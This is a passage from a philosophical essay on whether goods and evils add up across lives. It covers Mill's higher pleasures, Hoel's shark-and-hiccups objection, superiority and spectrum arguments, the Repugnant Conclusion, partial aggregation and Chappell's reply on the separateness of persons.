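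The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted, long before Crisp wrote, that an oyster's life could be better than a human one if it lasted long enough. Kraut (2024) thinks McTaggart was wrong because he overlooked that enough distinctively human goods are better than any amount of the oyster's. Kraut finds this idea in Plato and Aristotle.

Mill may have thought that quality and quantity both count, and that normally one can make up for the other. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), compares him to someone who cares only about wine, who might prefer a glass of excellent wine to a bottle of poor wine but would take a bottle of slightly worse wine over a thimbleful of the best. Saunders points out that Mill writes of refusing "any quantity" of a lesser pleasure only in a conditional sentence, about pleasures that competent judges place very far above others, and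 that he limits it to the quantity a human being could experience. On this reading, pleasures are higher or lower by degree rather than divided into two classes, so chess is higher than draughts, and draughts is higher than pushpin, a simple children's game.

F. H. Bradley objected that nobody can calculate a sum of pleasures without first reducing them to the same denomination. Saunders grants that there may have to be an exchange rate, but denies that it has to be in terms of quantity. He believes this solves the problem of Haydn and the oyster, but it does so only for lives of limited length. If each unit of Haydn's pleasure counts for 1,000 of the oyster's because of its quality, the oyster needs 7.7 million years to catch up instead of 7,700, and the angel can offer it a life that long.

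To prefer Haydn's life to an oyster's, however long the oyster lives, one needs a stronger claim. *Is Qualitative Hedonism Incoherent?* (Riley 1999) defends a reading of Mill on which people experience some pleasures as infinitely more pleasant than others, though no pleasure is itself infinitely pleasant. The difficulty is that a moment of the higher pleasure would then outweigh any amount of the lower one, so a minute of chess might be worth more than a lifetime of good meals.

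### Hoel's hiccups and sharks

In 2022 the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel applied a similar objection to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In *Why I am not an effective altruist*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he quotes a passage about a choice between preventing one person's death in a shark attack and preventing a googolplex of hiccups (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros). According to the passage, if hiccups are bad at all, some number of them must be worse than the attack. Hoel disagrees. He thinks nobody could justify feeding a little girl to sharks to prevent hiccups, however many there were, because the two evils differ in quality and not just in quantity.

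Hoel's follow-up, *We owe the future, but why?*, traces the mistake to a picture of good and evil as "big mounds of dirt", in which any mound can be swapped for another of the same volume. On this view, if history went on long enough, the stubbed toes would make a mound as large as the Holocaust's, which Hoel thinks refutes the picture. He also argues that utilitarians who avoid such results by adding further goods leave the theory with little content.

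Hoel argues that goods and evils are only partially ordered, not "well-ordered", so some can be ranked against each other and others can't. This combines two claims that don't fit together.

Some pairs of options may have no ranking. Suppose a traveller ranks one hotel above another only if it is both cheaper and quieter. Then a cheap, noisy hotel and an expensive, quiet one have no order. But if hiccups and the shark attack were like these hotels, the attack would not be worse than the hiccups, and there would be no reason to save the girl. Norcross (1997) makes this point in *Comparing Harms* about killing one person to cure a vast number of headaches. If the two outcomes are incomparable, a rule that permits any act with no better alternative permits the killing, while a rule that an act must be at least as good as every alternative forbids both the killing and letting the headaches continue.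 Most people who object to the killing accept neither conclusion and think the death is worse than the headaches.

The claim that a shark attack is worse than any number of hiccups is a ranking, and it doesn't require any gaps. Philosophers call this kind of ranking superiority. Hoel seems to hold this view. He predicts that people in a worldwide vote would choose to save the girl, and he says in his follow-up that the Holocaust is worse than a stubbed toe, although no number of stubbed toes adds up to it.

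Hoel, replying to critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the idea to duties. He suggested that donating enough to save one life on average might be admirable without being equivalent to pulling a drowning child out of a pond. This is a separate claim, since one could accept it and still think the two deaths would be equally bad.

Hoel rejects the idea that evils add up, but "well-ordered" is the wrong term for what he wants to deny. A set is well-ordered if all its members stand in one ranking and every collection of them has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Amounts of pain on a continuous scale are not well-ordered, because half of any amount above zero is smaller still, so there is no smallest one. A utilitarian who believes in such a scale therefore already agrees that evils aren't well-ordered.

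### A ranking without adding up

The utilitarian position depends on the Archimedean condition, which Nebel lists among the requirements for adding lengths. For evils, it means that however bad one thing is, enough of any lesser evil is at least as bad. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) gives an example for goods. Someone may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would probably choose Copenhagen if they could stay there for enough extra days.

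Some simple rankings violate this condition. One example ranks outcomes by their number of shark attacks and uses the number of hiccups only to break ties. Football leagues rank teams in the same way, by points and then by goal difference.

- One attack and no hiccups (1, 0) is worse than no attacks and a googolplex of hiccups.
- One attack and five hiccups (1, 5) is worse than one attack and four hiccups (1, 4).

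This ranking compares every pair of outcomes consistently. It is also well-ordered, because any collection of outcomes includes some with the fewest attacks and, among those, one with the fewest hiccups. The ranking that best fits Hoel's judgment is therefore well-ordered, although he says evils are not.

What this ranking excludes is adding. If a hiccup had a badness of 0.001 and a shark attack a badness of 10 million, ten billion hiccups would be as bad as the attack. Changing the figures changes only how many hiccups it takes. One might conclude that the attack must be infinitely bad, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that this is a mistake. With a attacks and h hiccups, let the badness of an outcome be

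B = a + h / (h + 1)

One hiccup then has a badness of 1/2, three hiccups 3/4, and a googolplex just under 1, while one attack has a badness of exactly 1. All the numbers are finite, and they rank the outcomes in the same order as the two-step comparison. But each further hiccup counts for less, and the millionth adds only about a trillionth. If each hiccup happens to a different person, the millionth person's hiccup hardly matters, although it feels exactly like the first person's. Happiness utilitarians can't accept that, because they think a given amount of suffering counts the same whoever feels it.

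One thing is strongly superior to another if a single instance of it is better than any number of the other, and weakly superior if *some* number of instances is better than any number of the other. W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, which is strong superiority. James Griffin made the weaker claim that enough years at a very high level of well-being, perhaps fifty, are better than any number of years that are barely worth living. Kraut's "sufficient supply" of human goods is also a form of weak superiority. Davies points out in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures* that Mill's sentence about "any quantity" can be read in more than one way. On the strongest reading, even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one.

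### The spectrum argument

Superiority is consistent, but there is a strong argument against it. Suppose one person suffers an hour of the worst agony, a pain labelled 100. Nearly everyone would say it is worse for ten people each to suffer an hour of very slightly milder pain, labelled 99. The next step is a hundred people who each suffer an hour at 98, and so on, with ten times as many people at each step, down to an hour of hiccups at 1.

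| Step | People | Pain level | Total by the utilitarian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 990 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 9,800 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 50 | 5 × 10⁵¹ |
| 99 | 10⁹⁹ | 1 | 10⁹⁹ |

If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then it is worse for 10⁹⁹ people to have hiccups than for one person to be in agony, and 10⁹⁹ is far smaller than a googolplex. The argument works without the totals in the last column, and the pain levels can be mere labels, as long as each pain is slightly milder than the one before. So even someone who doubts that pains come in amounts has to answer it.

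Norcross uses a chain of harms that runs from one death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. A critic who thinks that death is worse than any number of headaches has to find a step where no number of the milder harms is worse than one of the more severe harms. Norcross considers placing that step between death and mutilation, since death takes away everything a person has. But then it would be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated, and he doubts that anyone who thought seriously about this could believe it. He finds a break lower down, for instance between a broken ankle and a sprain, even less plausible.

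Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that spreading the break over many small steps cannot remove it. If the ranking is complete and transitive, any chain whose first member is weakly superior to its last must contain a member that is weakly superior to the next. Suppose the chain runs from agony to migraine to hiccups, and five agonies are worse than any number of hiccups, which makes agony weakly superior to hiccups. If five agonies are also worse than any number of migraines, agony is weakly superior to migraine. If not, some number of migraines, say 3,000, is at least as bad as five agonies. Those 3,000 migraines are then worse than any number of hiccups, so migraine is weakly superior to hiccups. Repeating the argument shows that such a chain, whatever its length, has a break between two neighbours.

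The break need not be strong. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods worth 5, 3 and 2, where each extra copy of a good adds half as much value as the previous copy. Any number of copies of the good worth 2 total less than 4, so the good worth 5 is strongly superior to it. But copies of the good worth 3 can approach a total of 6, which is more than 5, and copies of the good worth 2 can approach 4, which is more than 3, so no good is strongly superior to the next best. The example still contains the weak breaks that the theorem requires. Two copies of the best good, for instance, are worth 7.5, which is more than any number of copies of the second.

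This way out depends on letting each copy count for less. Critics lose it if they accept Weak Independence, the principle that if one thing is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first never makes a larger whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that under this principle, if enough of one thing outweighs any amount of another, a single unit of it does too. Suppose 1,000 migraines are at least as bad as one agony. If we replace five agonies one at a time, then 5,000 migraines are at least as bad as five agonies. Weak Independence therefore rules out Griffin's view that small amounts of the better good can be replaced but large amounts cannot.

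Someone who accepts completeness, transitivity and Weak Independence, and who thinks agony worse than any number of hiccups, must therefore believe in a sharp break somewhere on the scale of pain. Suppose it falls between levels 62 and 61. A doctor who could spare either one patient an hour of pain at 62 or everyone alive an hour at 61 would have to spare the one patient, though perhaps neither the doctor nor the patient could tell the two pains apart.

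Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find such a break hard to believe in when pleasures differ only slightly in intensity, but think it may be acceptable if several different things make a life good. This makes superiority a more natural view for pluralists than for hedonists. A pluralist can also deny that any chain of small steps leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's, because understanding a piece of music is not a more intense version of floating in a warm bath. But understanding comes in degrees too, and Saunders's series from chess through draughts to pushpin begins such a chain. Hoel's own example is even easier to divide into small steps, since a pain can fade gradually from agony to discomfort.

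Others give up transitivity. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that a series of changes, each definitely for the worse, can add up to a change for the better. Norcross applies this to a trolley driver with three buttons. One button leads to one death, another to a million broken legs and the third to ten billion mild headaches, and doing nothing leads to all three. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better. Norcross finds transitivity much more certain than the intuition about headaches. Happiness utilitarians must accept transitivity, because they rank outcomes by a number and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

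### Imprecise and incomplete rankings

The theorem about neighbouring steps assumes that any two outcomes have an exact ranking, which many philosophers doubt. In 2016 Derek Parfit suggested that comparisons between very different outcomes are imprecise. One outcome may be neither better nor worse than another without being exactly as good, just as nobody can say precisely how much better one novelist is than another. If some steps in the chain are like this, then not every step makes things worse, and the argument doesn't show that enough hiccups would be worse than the great pain.

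Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also have a version of their theorem for incomplete rankings. It uses "minimal superiority", which Knutsson restates for evils. One evil is minimally worse than another if, for some number of the first, no number of the second is worse. If agony is minimally worse than hiccups, then some pain in the chain is minimally worse than the pain just below it. This is milder than a sharp break, because the doctor would not have to think that the hours at level 62 are worse than an hour at level 61 for everyone alive, only that the hour for everyone alive is not worse.

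This reply is still hard to accept, because ordinary imprecision goes away when one side improves enough. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music will choose law if the salary is high enough. But in the chain, multiplying the number of sufferers by a billion, and then by a billion again, must never settle which is worse, even though the two pains are almost the same. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz pointed out in 2018 that the reply therefore needs an unusually radical kind of incomparability.

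Another reply is that the break exists but its location is vague. A man goes bald if he loses enough hairs, although no particular hair seems to make the difference. This could explain why each step in the chain looks harmless. But little depends on whether a borderline man counts as bald, whereas the break is supposed to determine whether billions of people's pain can outweigh one person's. It is just as strange for such a break to exist if its location is vague.

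### Small risks of disaster

A different argument needs no long chain. People drive across town to buy something for a headache, although any drive carries a small risk of death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, turns this into an argument with two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

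It is plausible that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. Five of them would die on average, and, if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%. The argument then assumes that these risks are better than five million headaches, because each person would choose the risk over a headache. One in a million is roughly the risk of dying on a car journey of a few hundred miles. By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

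The argument applies to Hoel's imagined vote. Each voter would presumably refuse to feed the girl to the sharks. But suppose each of a googolplex of voters could avoid a hiccup by accepting a chance of two in a googolplex of being the sharks' victim. Walking to the kitchen for a glass of water to stop the hiccups carries a far greater risk of a fatal fall. If everyone accepts, two people on average will die to spare the voters a hiccup each.

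Hoel could say that the voters risk only their own lives, while the girl would die for other people's comfort. That is a good reason not to throw her to the sharks, but it is about consent, not how bad the outcomes are. A more direct reply rejects the second premise and says that the outcome with five deaths may be worse even if every person is better off taking the risk. This would mean denying that whatever gives each person better prospects is better overall, a principle closely related to the one behind Harsanyi's theorem. People who deny it must sometimes stop everyone from taking a risk that everyone has good reason to take.

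Another possibility is to treat sufficiently small chances as zero. But if ten billion people each run a one-in-two-billion risk of death, five will die on average, so ignoring each person's risk means ignoring all five deaths. Public decisions involve similar risks. Norcross notes that a higher speed limit makes travel slightly more convenient for many people and kills a few, yet most of us think raising the limit is sometimes right.

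### The repugnant conclusion

The same arithmetic applies to good lives. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a total happiness of 80, adding up to 800 billion. Nine trillion people with a total happiness of 0.1 each have 900 billion between them, so happiness utilitarians must judge the larger population better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. In his example, the lives in the larger population might contain nothing good except muzak and potatoes.

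Hoel describes the lives in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion as worse than those in the worst slums of Bangladesh. That is misleading, because they are by definition slightly better than feeling nothing. What such a life would look like depends on where zero lies on the scale of happiness. Tännsjö accepts the conclusion partly because he thinks that most people's lives, including comfortable ones, are not far above zero. Hoel's larger complaint is that the conclusion also applies to real populations. He argues that a utilitarian seeking the most happiness per dollar and per acre would keep trading away nature reserves and opera houses to make room for more people. Whether this follows depends on how much crowding would reduce happiness, but the theory has no principle that requires a utilitarian to stop when the lives become drab.

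A chain of small steps also leads to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely above zero is better than ten billion people at 80. The chain compares the ten billion with 100 billion at 79, then a trillion at 78, and so on, and each larger population seems better than the one before. To resist the conclusion, a critic must find a step at which a larger number of slightly less happy people is no longer better. William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* Hoel reviews, inclines towards accepting the conclusion because he finds its premises so hard to deny, although he doesn't think anyone should be very confident of any view on the matter.

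One way to avoid the conclusion is to let each extra life with low happiness add less value to the world than the one before, as the hiccups did in the formula above. The total value of such lives then stays below a ceiling, however many there are. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention this proposal but note that Parfit and Theodore Sider discussed it without endorsing it. Its most serious problem is that if extra miserable lives also count for less and less, creating another billion tortured people hardly makes a large world worse. Ranking populations by average happiness is no better, because one very happy person would then be preferable to a planet of slightly less happy people.

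Parfit also applied the question to a single life. He would rather live for a "Century of Ecstasy" than for ever in a "Drab Eternity" of muzak and potatoes, even if every day of the eternity was worth living. The choice is like the one between Haydn's life and the oyster's. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that a person can consistently believe that enough of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one within a life, but not between lives, or the reverse. In 2021 Tännsjö joined a group of philosophers and economists who argued that a theory of population need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. Every known way of avoiding it has its own problems, as the breaks in the chain show.

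### Counting only relevant claims

Some philosophers argue about what people owe to one another rather than how to rank outcomes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. If an hour of this pain has a badness of 1,000 and each viewer would lose 0.01 of happiness, the losses of 100,000 viewers would equal his pain, and a real audience is thousands of times larger. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

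Comparing people one at a time seems to go too far in the other direction, since it suggests that one person's death outweighs any number of cases of paralysis. (John Taurek denied that numbers count even between equal harms.) Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in 2014, which philosophers call limited or partial aggregation:

1. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
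2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims.

To decide which claims are strong enough to count, Voorhoeve asks when people may put their own interests ahead of a stranger's life. A man may save himself from paralysis instead of saving a stranger, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. So avoiding paralysis is relevant to saving a life, but avoiding a headache is not. In the bus route example, each passenger gains 0.01 points and each depressed patient gains 5. If a claim has to be at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing one, the passengers' claims are irrelevant, and the council should fund the treatment however many people take the bus.

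The chain of small steps is a problem here too. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from agony, a thousand people from broken legs, or a million from headaches. Broken legs are relevant to agony, and headaches are relevant to broken legs but not to agony. With all three options available, the headaches don't count, and the rescuer should help the people with broken legs. If the person in agony is out of reach, the headaches do count, and there may be enough of them to outweigh the broken legs. The rescuer's choice between these two groups therefore depends on a third option that the rescuer wouldn't take in either case. Voorhoeve accepts this because he thinks a claim's weight depends on what it competes with.

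Patrick Tomlin raised related problems in 2017. Suppose a death has a strength of 1,000, a broken leg 100 and a sprained ankle 10, and the threshold is still a twentieth. If one broken leg competes with 1,000 sprained ankles, the ankles are relevant and win by 10,000 to 100. If one death is then added to each side, the ankles are no longer relevant, because they compete with a death, but the leg still is, and its side wins by 1,100 to 1,000. Adding the same claim to both sides has reversed the result. Victor Tadros and others have replied that relevance should be local, so that the two deaths cancel out and the leg competes with the ankles alone. This removes the reversal but requires a more complicated rule for matching many claims of different strengths.

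Joe Horton argued in 2020 that cases involving risk refute every partly aggregative view. In a simple argument of this kind, a pill prevents a migraine but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the person who takes it. It seems right to give the pill to anyone who wants it, and this seems equally true for each of a billion people. But if all of them take it, about one person will die so that the others can avoid a migraine, and on a partly aggregative view one death outweighs any number of migraines.

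Seth Lazar argued in 2018 that one can consistently put a life above any number of headaches and still let people run small risks again and again. A natural way to do this is to judge people's claims by their prospects before the outcome is known, as Johann Frick had done in defending Scanlon's approach. Nobody then has a strong claim against handing out migraine pills that carry a tiny risk of death, but a particular person who is certain to die does have a strong claim to be saved. On this view, it is right to hand out the pills, and also right to save a known person from death instead of curing a billion migraines.

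Suppose, however, that exactly one of the billion pills is fatal, and a sealed list shows who will get it. Before opening the list, the doctors should hand out the pills, because everyone's risk is one in a billion. After reading the name, they should stop. But they knew before opening the list that whichever name they read would oblige them to stop. Defenders can answer that only a person whose death is certain has a complaint strong enough to require this. Partial aggregators who count the coming death from the start avoid this reversal, but they must withhold the pills from a billion people who all have good reason to want them. Happiness utilitarians say that, whether or not the list is open, the doctors should hand out the pills if the suffering from a billion migraines outweighs the happiness lost through one death.

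## Whether one experience, or one person, can replace another

Suppose that relieving a billion migraines does outweigh one death. The patient who dies has still lost everything, and the relief goes to other people. If their gain replaces what was lost, happiness is fungible, as money is. If their gain outweighs the loss without replacing it, then even though the trade was worth making, it caused a loss that no gain to others can replace.

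### Two pleasures in one life

In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell gives a simple case of fungible pleasures. Offered an equally pleasant massage of his left foot or his right, he is completely indifferent. He concludes that he values pleasure of that sort in general, and that the two pleasures are not separate goods. He calls the pleasure of a massage a "constitutive" means because it is part of the total he wants, whereas money is a means to a cup of coffee because it helps to bring the coffee about.

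The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that total well-being is just everyone's well-being taken together, so nobody can value the total for itself and the parts only as means. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, answers that this attitude is coherent, and is the correct one towards some goods, such as money. A saver may want £10,000 in the bank without caring about any particular pound.

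Similar questions arise about one person's experiences at different times. Lazar gets up at all hours to housetrain his Labrador, and he thinks the later benefit justifies the hardship without cancelling it. In *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2018) replies that someone with a mild headache today, a similar one coming tomorrow, and only one painkiller should be indifferent about which day to take it. That seems right, but Chappell accepts that other choices within a life involve goods that can't replace each other. Someone who becomes a human rights lawyer instead of a struggling artist may have chosen well and still reasonably regret the lost chance to create.

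A happiness utilitarian values a career only for the happiness it brings. If someone chooses law over another career and law brings more happiness, it is hard to see what they could regret, just as nobody who takes twenty dollars instead of ten regrets not having taken the ten.

### Regret for a lesser good

Michael Stocker argued in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990) that such regret shows that there is more than one kind of good. Johnson (1996), who defends him, gives the example of a person who has taken the most pleasant holiday available and still regrets missing a place that was almost as pleasant. The argument has four steps:

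1. It can be rational to regret giving up a lesser good, even after rightly choosing a greater one.
2. This is rational only if the greater good lacks something that the lesser one had.
3. If the two goods are of the same kind, the greater lacks nothing that the lesser had, because it is simply more of the same.
4. Therefore some goods differ in kind.

Thomas Hurka rejected step 3 in a 1996 article, and Hooker (1996) explains his main distinction. If you can give a friend either one pleasure or that pleasure and another, and you give both, you can't rationally regret not giving the single pleasure, because you did give it. But if you give ten units of pleasure to Ben instead of five to Ann, his ten don't include her five, so you can rationally regret that Ann got nothing, even though pleasure is the only good involved. Replying to reviewers of the article, Hurka (1996) says the same about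 pleasures at different times and pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

The example of bagels and philosophy depends on what pleasure is. If every enjoyable activity produces the same additional feeling, as Moen takes Bentham to hold, a person who chooses the bagels gets more of the same feeling the discussion would have given. Hurka's reply works better if pleasantness is a dimension of experiences that otherwise feel different, because the person then never experiences the pleasure of the discussion.

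McIntyre, another reviewer for BEARS, points out that someone who eats two bagels can feel too full and slightly regret not having eaten just one. Here the greater good does seem to include the lesser. A hedonist can answer that one bagel would have left the person comfortable, and that the second took away this pleasure.

A more serious problem is explaining why it should matter that the missing pleasure was Ann's. Johnson points out that if it matters because Ann deserved the pleasure, then justice is also a good, and if it matters because she is a friend, then friendship is also a good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* adds that someone who cares about Ann may reasonably regret her loss, but if pleasure is the only thing of moral value, "pleasure for Ann" has no moral value of its own, so the regret would not be moral.

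Stocker (1996) agrees that one can rationally regret Ann's loss, but says this makes the theory pluralist, because it treats each person as a separate "locus of value". He means more than a separate place, since he can't see how he could regret watching the film *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street when he would have had exactly the same pleasure on 83rd Street. Hurka answers that a theory has one kind of good if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good.

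Much of this dispute is about what to call a kind, but the two cinemas show a gap in Hurka's position. An evening at one is not part of an evening at the other, yet choosing one leaves nothing to regret. Hurka can say that two pleasures in one life at one time count as distinct only if they feel different. But Ann's pleasure and Ben's might feel exactly alike, so Ann's must be a separate loss because it is hers, not because of how it feels.

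### Four objections about separate people

John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Philosophers call the fact he had in mind the separateness of persons: each person has only his or her own life, so a gain to one does not repay a loss to another. His argument runs as follows:

1. A prudent person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and this is reasonable because the same person has both.
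2. Utilitarians apply the same rule to society, accepting one person's loss for another's larger gain.
3. Society is not a person who has both the loss and the gain.
4. Therefore the rule that suits one life does not suit society.

Rawls's argument is a strong objection to C. I. Lewis's proposal to compare populations by imagining that one person lives all the lives in turn. But as Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, utilitarians don't have to reach their view that way. Harsanyi, for example, started from a separate ranking for each person, and R. M. Hare thought that giving equal weight to everyone's interests simply is equal concern for everyone. Rawls's argument therefore undermines one route to utilitarianism, and critics still have to explain why losses and gains in different lives should be treated differently from those within one life.

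Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone whom others use for their benefit has only one life and "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". A visit to the dentist hurts, but the patient is better off later. If Ann had the pain and Ben got the healthy teeth, Ben's gain would not compensate Ann.

Nozick's utility monster takes this to an extreme. Suppose a town has 100 people and 100 loaves. A person with a loaf has 10 units of happiness, and a person without one starves, at −40. The monster gains 60 units from every loaf, however many it has already eaten. Moving a loaf from a townsperson to the monster lowers that person's happiness by 50 and raises the monster's by 60, so the total rises by 10 each time. The total is largest when the monster has all the bread and everyone else starves.

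Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine such a creature. The monster ends up with 6,000 units, 600 times what a well-fed person has. But to deserve all of humanity's resources, its life would have to be millions of times better than any we know. Real people also benefit less from each extra loaf. Chappell later suggested changing the story so that the monster starts in terrible agony, which each loaf relieves. Many people would then be much more willing to feed it. This suggests that part of the objection comes from concern for whoever is worse off, but the townspeople still get nothing in return for starving.

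In *Should the numbers count?*, John Taurek (1977) argues that suffering can't be added across people. He considers a rescuer who can save one stranger or five, denies that the numbers give the rescuer a reason to save the five, and suggests tossing a coin. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, because many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's having a migraine. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, had made a similar point. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, the total may be 2x, but nobody is suffering 2x. The argument is that pain is bad because of what it is like for the person in pain, so a sum that nobody feels can't be a further evil.

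Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people who add up pains think only that many small pains may together be as bad as one great pain, not that they are the same thing. Taurek seems to accept this within one life, where fifty headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine. Parfit thinks "more suffering" means the same when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek can't object that different people's pains are incomparable, because he compares them himself. Parfit, like Tännsjö, also points out that nobody feels the sum of the pains in one life all at once. If a sum had to be felt at one time to count, pain might never be a great evil, since people might not mind even an intense pain if it were short enough.

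A defender of Taurek can answer that one person does live through all fifty headaches, though not at once, and that the fifty are worse for that person than a migraine would be. When fifty people have one headache each, it isn't worse for any of them than a migraine would be. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the amount of pain stays the same when more people are in pain. Taurek needs the moral claim that the extra pain makes things no worse, so that a million people in agony are no worse than one. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed this except Lewis.

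Taurek also imagines that the one stranger is David, who would rather live than have the rescuer save the five. Taurek argues that David isn't morally deficient for preferring this, and concludes that the five deaths can't be a worse outcome than David's. Parfit replies that a person may prefer a worse outcome if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him.

Taurek also thought that choosing the larger group treats people like objects. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes Taurek's distinction between losses *to* people, which can't be summed, and losses *of* people, which we shouldn't count because people aren't possessions. Sanders disagrees and thinks the numbers are always relevant. Parfit says that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to each: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

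Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, described the picture that many critics find repellent: "It is as if sentient beings are receptacles of something valuable". If one receptacle breaks, it doesn't matter as long as another can hold its contents. This suggests an argument against happiness utilitarianism. If only experiences are good in themselves, people matter only as the places where experiences happen, and another person with equally good experiences could replace any of them. But people are not replaceable in this way, so something other than experience must matter.

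### Chappell's answer

Chappell divides the complaint that utilitarians treat people as receptacles into two parts. One is that utilitarians care about pleasure and not about the people who feel it. Suppose Bob is in agony and a utilitarian helps him only because this leaves less agony in the world. Chappell agrees that this attitude would be perverse, but a utilitarian can instead hold that the agony is bad because it is bad for Bob. If both kinds of utilitarian came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, only the one who cares about Bob would stop trying to remove it.

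The other part of the complaint is that utilitarians who do care about people still treat them as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, a consequentialist with only enough anti-venom for one of two poison victims. The total will be the same whichever she saves. Both plead with her, but she is as indifferent to the choice as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake, even though it would be permissible to save either victim.

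A doctor with one poisoned patient and two equally effective antidotes should be indifferent between them, because both serve the same end, that patient's survival. Connie's options, by contrast, serve two ends, one victim's survival and the other's. These ends are equally important, so she has no reason to favour either, but she should feel torn, which Chappell calls ambivalence. Afterwards she should regret the death of the victim she couldn't save.

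Connie mistakenly thinks that only one thing, total welfare, is good in itself. Chappell calls this "token-monistic" utilitarianism. A token is a particular instance of a kind, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter a. On his own "token-pluralistic" version, Ann's welfare is good in itself, and so are Ben's and everyone else's. The total is just the sum of these separate goods. A happiness utilitarian can accept this by treating each person's welfare as their happiness minus their suffering.

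| | One final good | A final good for each person |
|---|---|---|
| What is good in itself | Total welfare | Ann's welfare, Ben's welfare and so on |
| What a good utilitarian wants | The largest total | Each person's welfare, separately |
| Attitude to saving one of two equals | Indifference | Ambivalence |
| A small loss to Ann and a larger gain to Ben | The gain cancels the loss | The gain outweighs the loss, which is still regrettable |
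| The right act | The largest total | The largest total |

Two outcomes with equal totals are equally good on either version, but Chappell argues that this doesn't make their contents fungible, because things can have equal weight without being the same thing. Choosing whether to save a great painting or an equally great sculpture is different from choosing between two ways to save one painting. Chappell and Meissner add the example of an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She still mourns the painting, whereas someone who invests $5 to get back $10 has nothing to mourn. Even if a trivial benefit to one of the victims, such as an extra dollar, were enough to tip Connie's decision, she could still be torn between them.

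Chappell's version also fills the gap in Hurka's reply to Stocker. Ann's missing pleasure is a moral loss because her welfare is one of the things that are good in themselves. There is still only one kind of good, so a happiness utilitarian doesn't have to accept value pluralism in the usual sense, though Stocker would probably call the theory pluralist.

A happiness utilitarian may wonder why Connie should feel torn, since regret is unpleasant and lowers total happiness. Chappell's blog post *The Separateness of Persons* (2012) distinguishes attitudes that are fortunate, because they have good effects, from attitudes that are fitting, because they respond correctly to what is valuable. Connie's regret could be fitting without being useful. This distinction adds a second standard to the theory without adding another good to the sum.

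### Whether regret answers critics of the act

The two versions can really differ even if they always recommend the same acts, though a reader of the 2012 post objected that they can't. Two nephews may give their aunt the same present, one out of affection and the other in the hope of an inheritance, and she has good reason to care about their motives. Chappell thinks the people Connie treats as fungible could reasonably resent it.

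But Rawls and Nozick objected to what utilitarians would do. Suppose a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and nobody will ever find out. On Chappell's version, the surgeon should deeply regret the death, but killing the patient is still right if the total is larger. The regret doesn't help the patient, or the townspeople whose bread goes to the utility monster. Limited aggregation, by contrast, does change which acts are right.

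Lazar objects to Chappell that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do and has nothing to do with attitudes. His example is a nature reserve where managers have to cull some kangaroos so that the rest don't starve. He thinks it would be callous to feel no ambivalence about the killing, yet that killing some to save the rest is acceptable for kangaroos and not for people. He concludes that ambivalence can't be what distinguishes people. Chappell replies that if the managers should regret each death, then each kangaroo matters separately too. He thinks the rule against killing people for the greater good is an additional claim, which critics have to defend on other grounds.

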